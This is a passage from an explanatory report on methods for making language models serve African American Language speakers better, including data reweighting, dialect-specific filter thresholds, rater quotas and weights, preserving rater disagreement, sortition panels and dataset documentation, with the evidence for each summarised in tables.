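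The team also tried to make the models write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. One training method, GRPO, rewarded each reply with a score of roughly

R = 0.8 × log(1 + Σ pᵢ) + 0.2 × (similarity in meaning to a reference reply)

where pᵢ is a classifier's probability that dialect feature i is present. GRPO pursued the dialect part of this score most aggressively, yet its replies contained the fewest recognisable dialect features of the methods compared. For Llama, the one model whose writing people judged, neither they nor the model judges rated the GRPO replies the most dialectal. A developer who rewarded a count of AAL features could run into the same problem, and would also encourage the exaggerated style that many users dislike.

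Both teams began with mainstream text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* distinguishes resources built this way from those that start with speakers' own writing and add a mainstream counterpart. The second approach costs more for AAL, but it captures what AAL speakers ask about as well as how they phrase it.

### Raising the weight of scarce text

If a corpus already contains some useful AAL, the developer can show it to the model more often. A common formula sets the chance of drawing a text from category c at

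p_c = n_c^β / Σ n_j^β

where n_c is the amount of text in the category. With β at 1, each category appears in proportion to its size, and with β at 0 all categories appear equally often. Suppose AAL makes up 0.1% of a corpus, everything else forms one other category, and training lasts as long as one pass through the original corpus.

| β | AAL share of training | Times the model reads each AAL text |
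|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 |

The method works well in speech recognition. *Omnilingual ASR* tested several values of β and found that lower values reduced error rates for scarce languages. For those languages, training without extra weighting was by far the worst choice, and equal weighting was the best.

Those recordings were already sorted by language. A developer would have to use an unreliable dialect classifier to find AAL in web text. With β at 0.5, the model would also train 31 times on every page the classifier had wrongly labelled AAL.

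Repetition also encourages a model to memorise. *NE-BERT* (2026) trained a model for nine languages of northeast India, but had only 1,002 sentences in one of them, Pnar. It counted these 100 times when building the tokenizer, so that Pnar words would get a fair share of the vocabulary, then used the true counts to train the model.

Automatic methods for choosing weights can help one scarce variety at the expense of another. *GRAPE* (2025) compares several of these methods on eight target languages. One method sped up learning of Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but harmed Dutch and Danish, and another helped only Turkish. A developer who increased the weight of AAL would therefore need to check the effect on other varieties, such as Chicano English or Hawaiʻi Creole.

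### Recalibrating filters by dialect

When a filter scores AAL lower than mainstream text of the same quality, the developer can set a lower threshold for AAL. In the earlier example, where the scores of two groups of texts differed by half a standard deviation, lowering the second group's threshold by that amount would keep 10% of each. Each of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues compared would need its own adjustment.

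The developer first needs comparable texts in AAL and standard English. *How AI Fails* describes a simple way to build such a set, using 10,000 tweets that a dialect classifier rated more than 80% likely to be in AAL and 10,000 that it rated more than 80% likely to be in standard English. People would still have to judge which tweets are harmless, since a difference in average scores doesn't show which removals are mistakes.

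The adjustment works in the example because every score in the second group is lower by the same amount. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) found that real errors can be less regular. Surana trained toxicity classifiers on a sample of 200,000 news-site comments and tested separate thresholds for comments that mentioned particular groups. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was initially 19.9 points higher than for comments mentioning no group, and the new threshold reduced the gap only to 19.7. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 points to 11.2. The classifier scored most harmless comments near zero but gave a few very high scores, and no single threshold could separate those few from toxic comments.

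Surana also tried retraining the classifier with extra weight on rare combinations of group and label. The table shows the results for comments mentioning Black people.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmless comment mentioning Black people scores below a toxic comment mentioning no group | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Extra calibration error, compared with comments mentioning no group | 0.085 | 0.230 |
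| Extra error rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |

The reweighted classifier ranked comments better, but its probabilities became less reliable and it made more mistakes at the usual threshold. Someone auditing only the ranking would have judged the reweighting a success. The test set had only 146 comments mentioning Black people, and mentioning a group is different from writing in its dialect. Dialect may shift scores more evenly than identity terms do, in which case separate thresholds would work better for AAL.

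They would also depend on the same dialect classifier, and a lower threshold would let in more of the pages it mislabels.

### Quotas and weights for raters

A quota sets how many raters of each kind a developer recruits. It is the most direct remedy when a pool has too few people from a group, but the developer has to choose the right characteristic. Black and white raters judged AAL posts alike, so a quota for AAL speakers would suit those posts better than a racial one. Changing the instructions is cheaper than using a quota. Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) treats this result as evidence that part of the problem lies in labelling.

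Weighting corrects the proportions after the ratings are in. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the formula from survey research:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose 40 of 1,000 raters are Black and the target is 13%. Each Black rater counts 0.13 / 0.04 = 3.25 times, and each of the others 0.87 / 0.96 = 0.906 times. Unequal weights make the overall result less precise. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

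(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (40 × 3.25² + 960 × 0.906²) ≈ 826

The weighted pool is therefore about as informative as 826 people who count equally, which is a modest loss. But the estimate of Black people's preferences still comes from 40 raters. If 24 of them prefer a reply, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. With 130 Black raters, the margin would be about 8 points. Weighting gives the 40 more influence but adds no information about what Black people think. If only five of them are over 60, those five represent all older Black users.

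Weighting may also leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose 60% of the Black raters and 45% of the others prefer reply A to reply B. Weighting raises overall support for A from 45.6% to 47.0%, so B still wins.

Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and two equally common types of rater, one quicker to see offence. They removed half of the stricter type's labels and copied the remaining ones to restore the balance. A classifier trained on the rebalanced labels estimated how many people would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on the full set. Its yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed from that of a classifier trained on the unbalanced labels. For hate speech, a much rarer label, copying had no clear benefit except on the tweets that divided people most. The simulation also assumes that the remaining strict raters are typical of those removed, which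 a developer with 40 Black raters can't take for granted.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom judged five replies for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. All the prompts were about gender.

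Black participants rated the replies as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings, using the same number from each. The versions trained on white participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Toxicity did not differ significantly.

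The result shows only that the models trained on white raters' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the final replies. It doesn't show that Black raters' feedback makes a model worse. Human experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time, but groups may differ in what they count as emotionally aware. Country may also have affected the result if the Black participants were mostly American and the white participants were not. Every prompt was about gender, so the experiment can't show how the two sets of models would handle AAL or a conversation about racism.

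How the team handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. At least two people had rated each reply, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The team trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much each version lowered the toxicity score compared with no fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
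| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. It also gave the models roughly three times as many ratings to learn from, but the extra ratings can't explain the whole difference, because averaging did almost as well with one rating per reply, the same number as a majority vote. Keeping only the replies on which raters were unanimous did poorly, which is less surprising because that rule discards most of the data.

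An average still lets a large group outweigh a small one. If two raters give a reply 1 out of 5 for toxicity and the only Black rater gives it 5, a majority vote records 1 and an average records 2.3. The higher average is a sign that someone objected, but it doesn't show who objected or why. To find out whether Black raters object consistently, a developer has to keep each rating with the rater's background.

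### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM, released in 2024, is one of the few public preference datasets that pair ratings with detailed information about the raters. Participants talked with several models and scored alternative replies at each turn. Developers can use the information about raters to train a model on ratings from any subset of them. However, a varied pool of raters helps only if the replies they score also vary.

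For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People in every country differed widely in whether they preferred replies with religious or secular values and whether they put security or self-expression first. The English replies of 21 leading models matched only about 41% of the American participants' preferences. The team also tried to train models towards each set of values using PRISM's replies, but four standard methods all worked poorly because the replies to a given prompt were too similar.

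To remedy this, the team asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four independently. The share of reply sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%, and all four training methods then learned each set of values much better. Meta used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in the same five countries.

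The experiments concerned religious and social values, but the problem applies equally to dialect. If all four replies to the tenant discuss a single visit by the landlord, a rater who speaks AAL can't choose one that interprets the message correctly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the general point that a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. A developer could ask for replies that interpret an ambiguous message differently, but this would work only if the model writing them could already recognize the habitual meaning of "be".

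### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, a lottery designed to make the group resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this idea to 1,394 PRISM raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, age and religion, and used an algorithm that makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

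They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences. The "soft panel" method keeps everyone but weights each rater by the chance of being drawn:

L_soft = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

Here k is the panel size, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's choices. The formula equals the average training objective over all the panels the lottery could draw.

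The team trained versions of Llama with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the hard-panel version beat the version trained on all the raters in 61.8% of comparisons and a version trained on PRISM's own representative US sample in 57.6%. The soft-panel version beat the all-rater version in only 52.0%.

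The size of the hard panel's lead is puzzling, because the soft panel represents the average of all possible panels. The team may have drawn an unusually good panel, or training may have gone better on a small set of comparisons repeated many times. Training for fewer steps narrowed the lead but didn't remove it. Drawing several panels, along with some chosen purely at random, would help settle the question. The soft panel's small advantage over the all-rater version may not come entirely from representation either, since the soft panel also kept raters who had made many comparisons from counting more than others.

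The panel represents Black Americans poorly. A 13% quota would give it about 19 Black members. Only 56 of the 145 people were in the United States, so a Black rater in London could fill a place meant to represent Black Americans. The algorithm also meets each quota separately, so it could fill the places for Black people and for women without choosing any Black women.

The results are not broken down by race, so they don't show whether Black users would be better served. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the risk with an invented case in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an answer, but a model predicts the reverse. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, although its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

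### Documenting a dataset

Most of these methods depend on knowing what is in the data and who rated it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to record which varieties of a language a dataset contains and who its speakers and raters are. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets the same year. Datasheets cover more topics, including why a dataset's creators built it, how they collected the data, and which uses they advise against.

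A useful entry for the tenant's problem would state how many raters speak AAL, whether AAL speakers or a program wrote the AAL dialogues, and how often a native speaker found the dialect labels wrong. Without the raters' backgrounds, a developer can't calculate the weight of 3.25, and Sana and colleagues could not have run their lottery.

Collecting information about raters after the rating is finished is difficult, because the raters may have left and an outside labelling company may hold the only records. Publishing this information can expose people, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing only totals for each group, but outsiders then can't reweight individual ratings.

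Documenting a dataset doesn't change it. A developer could report in a datasheet that 4% of the raters were Black and still train on a majority vote. Documentation also can't include information that nobody recorded, such as the dialect of people who gave only their race.

### Comparing the methods

The costs in the table are rough and assume that the developer already has a training pipeline. The last column covers how well researchers have shown an effect on a trained model and whether that evidence concerns race or AAL.

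| Method | Cost | Problem addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping names or group terms | Low | Replies that change with a name or group label | Weak: mixed results for gender, race untested |
| Adding dialect versions checked by speakers | Medium | Too few dialogues in a dialect | Moderate for recognising national varieties, weak for AAL |
| Raising the weight of scarce text | Low | Too little influence on training | Strong for scarce languages in speech recognition, indirect for AAL |
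| Setting filter thresholds by dialect | Low, plus human checks | Filters that remove more of one dialect | Weak: little success with identity mentions, dialect untested |
| Rater quotas | High for new recruits | Too few raters from a group | Moderate: gains on public principles, not broken down by race |
| Rater weights | Low if backgrounds are known | A pool out of proportion to the public | Moderate in simulation, with a small gain in one trained model |
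| Keeping disagreement | Low | Minority judgments lost in a vote | Moderate: seven models, but only prompts about gender |
| Offering more varied replies | Low | Raters who can't choose the reply they want | Moderate to strong for social values, untested for dialect |
| Documentation | Low at the start, high later | Unknown speakers and raters | No direct effect, but other methods need it |

A developer could try several of these methods on the tenant's problem for a modest sum. AAL speakers could rewrite a few thousand existing housing questions, and other AAL speakers could choose between replies that interpret each question differently. Comparing the resulting model with a control trained on the same questions in mainstream English would show whether any improvement came from the dialect.
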